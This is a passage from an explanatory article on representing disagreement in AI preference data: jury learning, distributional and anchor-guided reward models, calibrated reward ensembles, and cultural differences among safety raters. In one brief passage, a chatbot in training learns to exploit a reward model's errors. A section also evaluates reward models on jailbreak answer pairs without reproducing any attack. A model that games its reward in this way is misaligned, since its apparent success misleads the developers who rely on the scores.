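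One item asks whether "He's a bad lot" implies that he is dishonest. The annotator wrote that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The model trained on pairs generated the same point, but the fine-tuned model instead generated the claim that he could also be a good person.

The average gains were small. These are the results for the small model Qwen3-4B on the inference task:

| Method | Correct label | AI judge recognizes the annotator (chance is 25%) |
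|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 50 past examples and a written profile | 54.5% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus pairs | 62.7% | 32.8% |

On the paraphrase task, the pairs raised recognition from 51% to 56%. Much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and training on several measures, so these figures may understate what prompting can now do.

The method uses four annotators per dataset, hundreds of examples from each and a separately trained add-on for every person, so it is far from scaling to a pool of 17,280 annotators. Chen and colleagues also say that developers should use models of specific annotators only with appropriate consent. That seems right, since a model that writes in someone's recognizable style imitates more of that person than one that predicts their toxicity rating.

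### When the output is a long answer

A jury for a chatbot has to choose between complete answers, because a religious and a secular answer to the grief question can't be averaged the way toxicity ratings can. Someone must therefore supply the candidate answers and pick a voting rule.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes such a system. Each juror is a personal reward model, which scores an answer on a few shared features and weights them by that person's taste. Only the weights differ between people, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. The chatbot writes several answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.

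Freedman tested this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose tastes depended on six moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated jurors ordered pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Real annotators would be harder to predict, because Freedman built the simulated ones from the same six features the model used.

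The test is more informative about voting. Juries of 30 people ranked answers to three questions under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, all four rules produced the same winner in 7 of 9 cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so for only one of the three questions. On the gender equality question, the mixed jury chose one answer when only first choices counted and another under the Borda count. The voting rule therefore mattered most for mixed juries, the kind a developer would want for a diverse public.

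Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes. Unlike the Borda count, instant-runoff voting gives the same result when the chatbot adds a near-copy of an answer.

As with preference datasets, the candidate answers limit what a jury can choose. If the chatbot writes only secular answers to the grief question, even a jury of twelve people like Ana will choose a secular one.

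## How can a reward model represent a range of preferences?

Jury learning requires a record of who cast each vote, which many preference datasets lack. A developer who has only the vote shares can train an ordinary reward model on soft labels, but the model then learns to give two answers equal scores whenever the vote splits 50-50. The answers might be two bland ones that nobody minds, or a prayer and a joke that half the users love and the other half can't stand. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs either a reward model that outputs more than one number per answer or more than one reward model.

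### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose theorem links Bradley-Terry training to the Borda count, also proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning. They built two versions of a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which should reflect how the answer's value changes with the hidden context.

The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, which together describe a bell curve of scores. To predict a comparison, imagine drawing one score from each answer's curve and letting the higher one win. The difference between two such draws also follows a bell curve, so

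$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The training loss for a vote for A is $-\log$ of this probability. The formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work on paired comparisons in 1927.

In the grief example, suppose the religious answer has a mean of 0.36, the secular one has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$ is about 0.25, and $\Phi(0.25)$ is 60%, which matches the vote.

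A bell curve has a single peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. The categorical version instead starts from a fixed list of evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1 (ten of them in the experiments) and outputs a probability for each. Its loss for a vote for A over B is

$$-\log \sum_i \sum_j \hat{p}_i(A)\,\hat{p}_j(B)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if score $i$ is higher than score $j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. With only the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, the model could place 60% of the religious answer's probability on 1 and 40% on 0, and all of the secular answer's on 0.5. This also predicts a 60% vote, and both camps stay visible.

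The range for a contested answer should stay wide even with unlimited votes, whereas uncertainty from having too little data shrinks as votes accumulate. In one synthetic test, a hidden variable made every answer above 0.8 worth either a lot or nothing, and the model correctly gave those answers wide ranges.

### Measuring how much context is missing

The ranges also provide a summary figure for a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt $r^2$, which statisticians use to measure how much of the variation in an outcome their data explain:

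$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu]}{\text{Var}[\mu] + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

The numerator of $r^2$ is the variance of the means across answers, and the denominator is that variance plus the average variance within an answer's range. If half the answers have a mean of 0, half have a mean of 2, and every standard deviation is 1, then $r^2$ is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A low value suggests that the model's input lacks much of what drives people's choices.

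They tested this in 2023 by training Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The original data hid the difference badly. The harmlessness comparisons mostly had prompts written to provoke bad behavior, so a model could tell from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. (When GPT-3.5 used the original standard, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.)

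| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without being told about it. But the helpfulness data alone scored 0.89 with one version and 0.63 with the other, so the score depends on the model as well as the data. It is more useful for comparing datasets under one method than for estimating how much people disagree. The conflict in this test was also unusually sharp, because the researchers had created it deliberately.

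### Scoring an answer by the low end of its range

A developer can use the ranges to make a chatbot more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value that its score has a 99% chance of exceeding. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is about $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose an unsafe answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but harmful, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher 0.01 quantile, at −0.2 compared with −2.7.

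They tried this on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. One answer in each pair was safe and the other wasn't. They also checked how often each reward model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the unsafe answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
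| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by low quantile | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by low quantile | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% came entirely from scoring answers by the low quantile. When answers were scored by the mean, both new models preferred unsafe answers more often than the standard one did. The test also covered only the reward models, not a chatbot trained on them. Its jailbreaks worked on the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so the result matters today mainly as the first demonstration of the idea.

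Ranking answers by a low quantile of people's scores is a cautious rule that suits questions about safety better than questions about grief. Suppose 60% of people score a religious answer to a grieving user at 8 and 40% score it at 2, while everyone scores a list of support groups at 4. The religious answer has the higher average (5.6), but its low quantile is 2, so the rule ranks the list first. If developers applied the rule to every prompt, a chatbot would tend to give answers that nobody strongly dislikes, even when most people would prefer a different one. The choice of quantile determines how small a group can block an answer, and the data can't show which quantile is right.

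### Why votes alone don't fix the ranges

The mean-and-variance version has a mathematical flaw, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out to repair. They call it the Gaussian model. If you multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number $c$, the predictions stay the same:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{c\mu_A - c\mu_B}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_A^2 + c^2\sigma_B^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

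A gap of 3.6 between two mean rewards, with standard deviations of 10, predicts the same 60% vote as a gap of 0.36 with standard deviations of 1. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, because different settings fit the data equally well. In the Bradley-Terry model, only adding a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula assumes noise of a fixed size.

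Multiplying all the scores by one number would be fairly harmless, because $r^2$ and the ranking of answers, whether by mean or by low quantile, would stay the same. But annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ between prompts. A model could give answers about grief a standard deviation of 1 and answers about productivity a standard deviation of 10 without contradicting any vote. A developer who sorted prompts by the width of their ranges to find the contested ones might therefore be sorting by arbitrary differences in scale that arose in training. In practice, one network computes all the scores, which probably limits how much the multipliers differ.

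Many datasets also have just two answers per prompt. One vote share then has to determine two means and two standard deviations.

The categorical version has the same problem. The developer chose its scores, which run from 0 to 1, and its loss depends only on which score is higher. Spacing the ten scores unevenly would not change the training, but it would change the variances.

### How two quality thresholds fix the scale

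Suppose people also judge each answer separately, and say whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Fang and colleagues treat these judgments as two thresholds on the score scale, $\tau_1$ and a higher $\tau_2$, and call them anchors. If an answer's scores follow a bell curve, the share of people who place it above threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

Write $z_k$ for the number at which $\Phi(z_k) = q_k$. Then $\mu - \tau_1 = \sigma z_1$ and $\mu - \tau_2 = \sigma z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $\mu$ and gives

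$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and that 84% of people place an answer above 0 and 50% place it above 1. Since $\Phi(1)$ is about 84% and $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0. The standard deviation is therefore (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, and the mean is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. If only 69% had placed the answer above 0, $z_1$ would be 0.5. The mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 2, so people would rate the answer the same on average and disagree about it more.

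Adding a second threshold at 1 makes a change of scale detectable. If the mean and standard deviation both increase from 1 to 10, the share of the distribution above 0 stays at 84%, but the share above 1 rises from 50% to 82%.

The thresholds have to be far enough apart that the second share adds useful information to the first, but not so extreme that nearly every answer falls on the same side.

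Fang and colleagues train the model with the usual loss on vote shares plus a penalty for wrongly predicting whether an answer falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the model recovered both, unlike the version without thresholds. It also kept an advantage when they scrambled up to 40% of the threshold labels.

### Results on four datasets

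Existing preference datasets rarely include separate judgments of quality, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI. They used three judges in turn: the existing reward model Skywork and two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Each judge scored every answer. The researchers set two thresholds so that about a quarter of the answers scored below both and about a quarter scored above both.

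The table shows how often the resulting reward models built on the smallest Llama model tested (1 billion parameters) picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Gaussian, no thresholds | Thresholds from Skywork | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
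| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Adding thresholds nearly always improved on the plain Gaussian model. In three of the 12 threshold results, a model without thresholds did better, so Fang and colleagues slightly overstate the improvement over the other methods when they call it consistent. The biggest gain, on MultiPref, was over models that did worse than chance. With an 8-billion-parameter model, thresholds raised the Gaussian model's accuracy on MultiPref from 78.3% to between 80.7% and 83.1%, but hardly changed it on HelpSteer2 (88.2% without thresholds, 87.6% to 88.8% with them).

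On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the small models all scored between 55% and 61%. The best model with thresholds beat the best one without them by at most 1.2 percentage points.

The thresholds may also have helped simply because the labels used with them carry a lot of information about which answers are good. Skywork, which supplied labels, scores 93.1% on RewardBench on its own, far above any model in the table. A fair comparison would give the same labels to a Bradley-Terry model, but Fang and colleagues don't report one. Copying the judge can't fully explain the improvement, though, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels reached 83.1%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone scores 81.7%.

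Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot answers and to train a small chatbot. The threshold versions made the best choices, and ranking answers by a lower quantile improved those choices further. In chatbot training, the plain Gaussian model's results soon deteriorated as the chatbot learned to exploit the model's errors, while the threshold versions continued to perform well. Another reward model, UltraRM-13b, graded the answers, so these results show agreement with another AI model.

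None of these tests measures whether a wide range corresponds to real disagreement among people. The benchmarks have one correct choice per pair, and the "votes" in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models.

### Whose standard do the thresholds carry?

When an AI judge supplies the labels, the thresholds mark what that judge rates as poor or good. The DeepSeek judges scored answers on six criteria weighted by Fang and colleagues. Factual correctness and instruction-following counted for a quarter each, completeness for a fifth, and clarity, conciseness and safety for a tenth each. The criteria don't include whether an answer comforts anyone or suits the reader's beliefs. For the grief question, the votes would still come from people like Ana and Elise, but the scale would come from criteria that leave out what they disagree about.

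Using a single judge also undermines the derivation, because the 84% and 50% in the example were shares of people. The judge gives each answer one verdict, so there is no share to measure. The network can still output a probability of 84%, but this reflects how well it can predict the judge's verdict from the text. An answer could get a wide range because people are divided over it or because DeepSeek's score is hard to predict. The simulation didn't test this, since its threshold labels came from the same simulated opinions as its votes.

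A developer could avoid both problems by asking people for the labels. The Malaysian participants already marked each answer as acceptable or not, which gives labels for one threshold. Asking them whether each answer was good would give labels for the other. This would cost more than running DeepSeek, and the developer would have to check that people in different countries mean the same thing by "good".

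### A set of complete reward functions

Ranges of scores have another limitation that thresholds don't fix. The formula draws the two answers' scores independently, as if a different person had judged each answer.

Suppose each grief answer also comes in a version with spelling mistakes. Nearly everyone prefers the clean version, whatever their religious beliefs. If all four answers have equally wide ranges, the model can predict that the clean versions win 99% of the time only if their means are far above those of the misspelled ones. But then it also predicts that the misspelled religious answer loses to the clean secular one about 98% of the time, although most believers would still choose the religious answer. The model cannot represent that the people who like one religious answer are the same people who like the other.

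*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several complete reward functions. Each function gives every answer a single score, so it represents one consistent point of view, and disagreement appears as differences between the functions' scores. Of five functions, three could prefer a religious answer and two a secular one, while all five prefer correct spelling.

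Their aim is pairwise calibration: for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that prefer one should equal the share of people who do. Formally, an ensemble has reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. For a given pair of answers, let $v_j$ be 1 if function $r_j$ scores the first answer higher and 0 if it doesn't. The total weight of the functions that prefer the first answer is then

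$$\hat{p} = \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$$

If $p^*$ is the true share of people who prefer the first answer and $\hat{p}$ is the ensemble's estimate of that share, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when the average of $(\hat{p} - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of answers is at most $\varepsilon$. An ensemble whose estimates are all off by 10 percentage points has an error of 0.01.

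The method needs several votes per comparison but no annotator identifiers. Halpern and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

### Why a rough match needs few functions

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt when the developer knows every vote share exactly. With $m$ answers, there is always such an ensemble with at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ reward functions, or 46 for ten answers. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find one in reasonable time for large $m$, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

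The proof concerns contradictions between vote shares. If everybody prefers A to B and B to C, then nobody with consistent tastes can prefer C to A. Such contradictions are much harder to spot when there are many answers and the shares are fractional. A fast method for finding perfect ensembles could also detect every contradiction, which would solve a ranking problem known to be NP-hard.

A rough match is much easier to achieve, at least in principle. Imagine picking $k$ people at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. The ensemble then works like an opinion poll. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the religious answer, the share in the sample has a variance of

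$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never larger than 1/4. This holds for every pair of answers, so the expected calibration error is also at most $1/(4k)$. At least one sample must do as well as the average sample, so some ensemble of about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. A typical miss of 10 points ($\varepsilon$ = 0.01) takes 25 functions, and a typical miss of 5 points takes 100. As with a poll, the number doesn't depend on the size of the population.

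The argument shows that a small ensemble exists but not how to build one, since nobody can observe a person's complete reward function. An ensemble can also have a low average error without including any function that represents a small group. A random sample of 25 people has a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and leaving that group out barely affects the average error.

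### Removing outliers

A well-calibrated ensemble could still include a reward function that most people would find extreme, and a chatbot trained on that function might behave badly. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair of answers. They call a function an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds

$$\beta \times (\text{lowest achievable rate}) + (\beta + 1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

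where the developer chooses $\beta$, which must be at least 2. They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(\beta - 1)$ of the total weight, and that removing them leaves an ensemble with an error of at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta - 1})^2$. The removal requires only the ensemble itself, because a function that disagrees with most people also disagrees with most of the other functions.

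This guarantee works best for people who mostly agree. Suppose the best single function disagrees with them 5% of the time and the ensemble typically misses vote shares by 1 point. With $\beta$ = 11, outliers are functions that disagree with people more than 67% of the time and together hold at most 10% of the weight. Without them, the typical miss is at most 11 points. In MultiPref, however, the majority in an average comparison is only 63%, so any function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. Even with $\beta$ = 2, a function would have to disagree more than 74% of the time to count as an outlier, and at that setting the theorem doesn't limit outliers' weight.

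The definition also doesn't distinguish harmful views from rare ones. If a small religious community has unusual preferences about most answers, the function that represents it might be removed.

### Training the ensemble

Since a perfect ensemble is out of reach, Halpern and colleagues build one step by step:

1. Train one reward function to match the vote shares as closely as it can.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the real vote share for each pair. This gives the remaining error.
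3. Train a new reward function on the remaining errors and add it to the ensemble.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the total error, then repeat from step 2.

In the grief example, the first function ranks the religious answer higher, so the ensemble predicts that 100% of annotators will choose it. Only 60% did, which leaves an error of −0.4 and pushes the second function towards the secular answer. If the second function ranks that answer higher, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the vote exactly. But the same weights apply to every pair in the dataset, so other pairs will still have errors, and later functions are added to reduce them.

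The researchers trained eight reward functions from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets: MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single function that always sides with the majority. When annotators split 60-40 on a pair, that function predicts that 100% will prefer the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of 0.16. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions did better on new prompts, and the gains leveled off at about six.

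Beating the ideal majority function is a low bar. Two opposite reward functions with equal weights would predict 50% for every pair, and this useless ensemble has a lower error than the ideal majority function whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. The results are more meaningful for PersonalLLM (76%) and the Reddit summaries (84%), though PersonalLLM's votes again come from reward models. The comparison also leaves out predictions from a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, which can predict a 60% vote too. An ensemble's advantage over such a model is that each function represents a coherent view, but the calibration error doesn't measure this.

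The small number of votes also limits the test's precision. With four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, even a perfect ensemble would have a measured mean squared error of 0.06 on pairs where the true share is 60%.

To check that the functions differed, the researchers used each one to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though least for the Reddit summaries. In one example, the researchers compared the answers that five functions ranked highest for the prompt "Is the bible based upon facts?" One stressed spiritual guidance, and another noted that some parts are historically confirmed and others symbolic. All five answers were cautious and neutral, and none would stand out as the choice of a believer or an atheist, perhaps because one model had written all the candidates.

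### Learning types of users

If a dataset records who cast each vote, a model can learn types of users directly. PAL, a 2024 method, represents each person as a mix of a few typical users in a learned space of preferences. It needs no demographic labels and can place a new user in that space from their first few choices, but it will poorly represent someone who is unlike any of the typical users.

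Halpern and colleagues object that people's preferences shift with context and that very small groups leave too little data to train on. They also worry that fitting a model closely to each person creates echo chambers, and they propose a small ensemble of reward models as a compromise.

Other researchers soften the training targets without modeling a range. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues convert "clearly better" into a preference strength of 0.9, "slightly better" into 0.7 and a tie into 0.5. They combine these values across annotators and criteria, then train the chatbot directly on the result. Their evaluation treats a prediction of 50% as ideal for contested pairs, so a model that correctly predicted a 75-25 split on such a pair would score worse than one that predicted an even split.

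### What a wide range tells a developer

A wide range means that something the model has no data on affects people's votes. The cause might be religion, but it might equally be a taste for long answers, an ambiguous prompt, careless clicking, or annotators with no real opinion. Disagreement between the reward functions in an ensemble is just as ambiguous, since it could be about religion or about bullet points. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with wide ranges to find the cause, which is probably the most useful thing most developers can do with them.

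Reading won't always be enough, because very different populations can produce identical vote shares. Take the religious answer, the secular answer and the list of support groups, and consider two populations:

| | Half the people rank them | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | religious, secular, list | list, secular, religious |
| Population 2 | secular, religious, list | list, religious, secular |

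Every comparison splits 50-50 in both populations, but the secular answer is the favorite of half the people in the second population and nobody in the first. An ensemble that copies either population is perfectly calibrated to both. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to find an ensemble that fits the votes, because without annotator identifiers, infinitely many populations could have produced the same votes.

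Linking two votes by the same person is enough to tell these two populations apart. In the first, everyone who prefers the religious answer to the secular one also prefers the religious answer to the list, while in the second, everyone with that preference likes the list best.

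## How much disagreement follows culture, and who must be sampled?

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can check whether the disagreement follows culture. If it does, annotators from one country can't represent people from another. If the disagreement is mostly between individuals within the same culture, recruiting more people may matter more than recruiting from more countries.

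### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records and found eight safety datasets with both geographic and demographic details of the raters. They assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as the Confucian or English-speaking zone. The zones reflect shared values and history more than geography, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone.

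They then fitted a multilevel model, which estimates differences between groups, people and items at the same time. For ratings on a scale, it is

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_E E_i + \beta_A A_i + \beta_G G_i + \beta_C C_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

$H_{ij}$ is the harmfulness rating that person $i$ gives item $j$, and $\beta_0$ is the average rating in a reference group. $E_i$, $A_i$, $G_i$ and $C_i$ are the person's ethnicity, age group, gender and cultural zone. Each other $\beta$ is how many points a group's ratings differ from the reference group's. The last three terms are again the person's strictness, the item's severity and a remainder, but $u_i$ now measures strictness relative only to others of the same background.

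The remainder, $\epsilon_{ij}$, combines the person's particular view of this item with passing influences such as fatigue. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give this situational noise a separate term, but estimating it cleanly requires repeated ratings by the same person.

For each dataset, Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without the zone term and tested whether the term improved the fit by more than chance would explain. They also checked how much it reduced the variance of $u_i$, the unexplained differences in strictness between people.

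| Dataset | What people judged | Groups judged the same items | Reduction in variance between raters | Better than demographics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | No | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot safety | Yes | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | Yes | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Harmful topics | Yes | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | Yes | 2.1% | No |
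| CREHate | Toxic posts | Yes | 1.1% | Yes |
| PRISM | Safety of their own chats | No | 1.1% | Yes |
| DIVE | Safety of AI images | Yes | None | No |

The zone improved predictions in six of the eight datasets but removed only about 5% of the variance between raters on average. Without CulturalFrames, whose large figure may partly reflect its nested design, the average is 2.7%.

The two failures have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of raters came from one zone, so there were few raters from other zones to compare them with. DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or Britain, and much of the information in their country of birth was probably already in their ethnicity.

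Culture can also change how other traits, such as gender, relate to ratings. In D3CODE, women in the English-speaking zone rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points less offensive. No other dataset showed clear evidence of such interactions, but D3CODE is the largest and the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone.

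### Why a group average says little about a person

The zone averages in D3CODE almost certainly differ, but only slightly. Compared with annotators in the English-speaking zone, those in the African-Islamic zone were on average 0.30 points stricter and those in the Confucian zone 0.19 points more lenient. Annotators within a zone varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. A randomly chosen annotator from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than one from the English-speaking zone only about 63% of the time. Zone accounts for about 1% of the variation in D3CODE's ratings.

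The ecological fallacy is inferring what a person thinks from their group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much knowing annotators' groups helps predict their individual toxicity ratings. They started with a model that had a separate output for each of 5,002 American annotators, then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random.

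The true groups did no better than the shuffled ones. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with true groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. No difference for any group was statistically significant.

The model already had each annotator's ratings of other comments, so this result doesn't show that background is useless for predicting the ratings of someone new. But the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found almost no gain for new annotators either. It also explained why background had seemed to help with familiar annotators. The improvement came mostly for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education nobody else shared, so the model could use that combination to identify them. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

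Both studies used only American annotators, so they can't rule out larger differences between countries. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten sets of ratings, a few with international raters, and found that personal details (demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes) never explained more than 10.6% of the variation. By comparison, such details explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election.

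A small difference between groups can change a decision. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another call a comment harmful. Knowing someone's country only raises your chance of guessing their answer from 50% to 55%, but the majorities in the two countries disagree. A developer who wants to know each country's majority view therefore needs to sample people from both.

The 5% figure may also understate the role of culture, because the zone term captures only how strict a group is overall. Disagreements over particular items that cancel out in a group's average end up in $\epsilon_{ij}$.

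### Comments that only one group finds harmful

Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into the four Inglehart-Welzel quadrants to find disagreements over particular items. They call an item culturally sensitive if they infer from the ratings that a majority in exactly one quadrant would find it harmful.

One comment in D3CODE calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how long it will take to wise up. All 5 raters from traditional, self-expression countries called the comment harmful, while none of the 8 from secular, self-expression countries did.

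For each quadrant $q$, the method estimates $H_q$, the probability that most people there would call the item harmful. It begins by treating every possible share of people, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, and then updates on the votes. After 5 harmful votes out of 5, $H_q$ is $1 - 0.5^6$, or 98.4%. After none out of 8, it is $0.5^9$, or 0.2%. The score for quadrant $q$ is

$$S_q = H_q \times \prod_{r \neq q} (1 - H_r)$$

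where $r$ runs over the other quadrants with enough varied raters (at least three). With these two quadrants, the score is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98. Any item that scores above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant counts as culturally sensitive.

Less traditional raters are sometimes the stricter ones. When a tweet praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality, 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular, survival countries.

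On average, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive, ranging from 3.0% in Severity to 13.9% in DIVE. Saakyan and colleagues interpret this as the share of content that a pool without the right raters would wrongly call safe. The actual share depends on which raters are missing. In D3CODE, 289 of the 485 sensitive comments were judged harmful only by the traditional, survival quadrant, and 12 only by the secular, survival quadrant. A pool drawn entirely from secular, self-expression countries would have missed 359 of the 485, or 8% of all usable comments. It would also have missed any comments that two or three of the other quadrants found harmful, which the definition of "culturally sensitive" excludes.

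However, chance could account for many of the flagged items. If eight people in each of two quadrants rated a comment, and everyone had the same 50% chance of calling it harmful, the score would flag about 26% of such comments even though the groups don't differ. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 would reduce this to about 7%. In the real datasets, the same change reduced the average flagging rate from 10.5% to 3.4%.

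Saakyan and colleagues don't report how many items the method flags when raters are shuffled between quadrants, so we don't know how much of the 10% reflects culture. The church comment is still convincing because the votes were so lopsided. D3CODE also deliberately includes many contested comments, so 10% is a poor estimate for ordinary content.

The method also doesn't settle what to do with a flagged comment. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with whichever group objects could lead to censorship and needless refusals. In the church example, doing so could suppress criticism of a powerful institution.

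### Can a language model stand in for missing raters?

Recruiting in every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the verdicts. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on ratings from three datasets. They also described each quadrant's values to GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash and asked them to answer as raters from that quadrant.

On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four models beat a program that always answered "unsafe". On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants, every model did about as well as that program or worse in two of the quadrants.

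These were small models, and the two prompted ones ran at low reasoning effort, so stronger models may do better. The target verdicts were also uncertain, since some came from only three people. But a better model can't extract information that a rater's background doesn't contain. On survey questions that people's backgrounds strongly predict, the best model Hu and Collier tested captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on real answers could explain. Adding a description of the rater helped little on ordinary rating tasks and sometimes made predictions worse.

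A simulated person's answers also depend on how the request is worded. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to describe a simulated person, from stating that she is a Hispanic woman to calling her "Ms. Garcia". In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer 72 survey questions as someone from a given country would. For all four countries tested, its answers were closer to those of real respondents when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. A developer who simulates Indian annotators therefore still needs to recruit some real ones to check the simulated answers against.

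Models may be more useful for deciding which items to send to people. After training on D3CODE, Gemma could separate culturally sensitive comments from unanimously safe ones with an F1 score of 0.72. Always answering "sensitive" would have scored 0.67, because the test contained equal numbers of each. The result didn't carry over to CREHate or DICES-990, so a developer would first need ratings from every quadrant on content similar to what the model will sort.

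### Who gets into the sample

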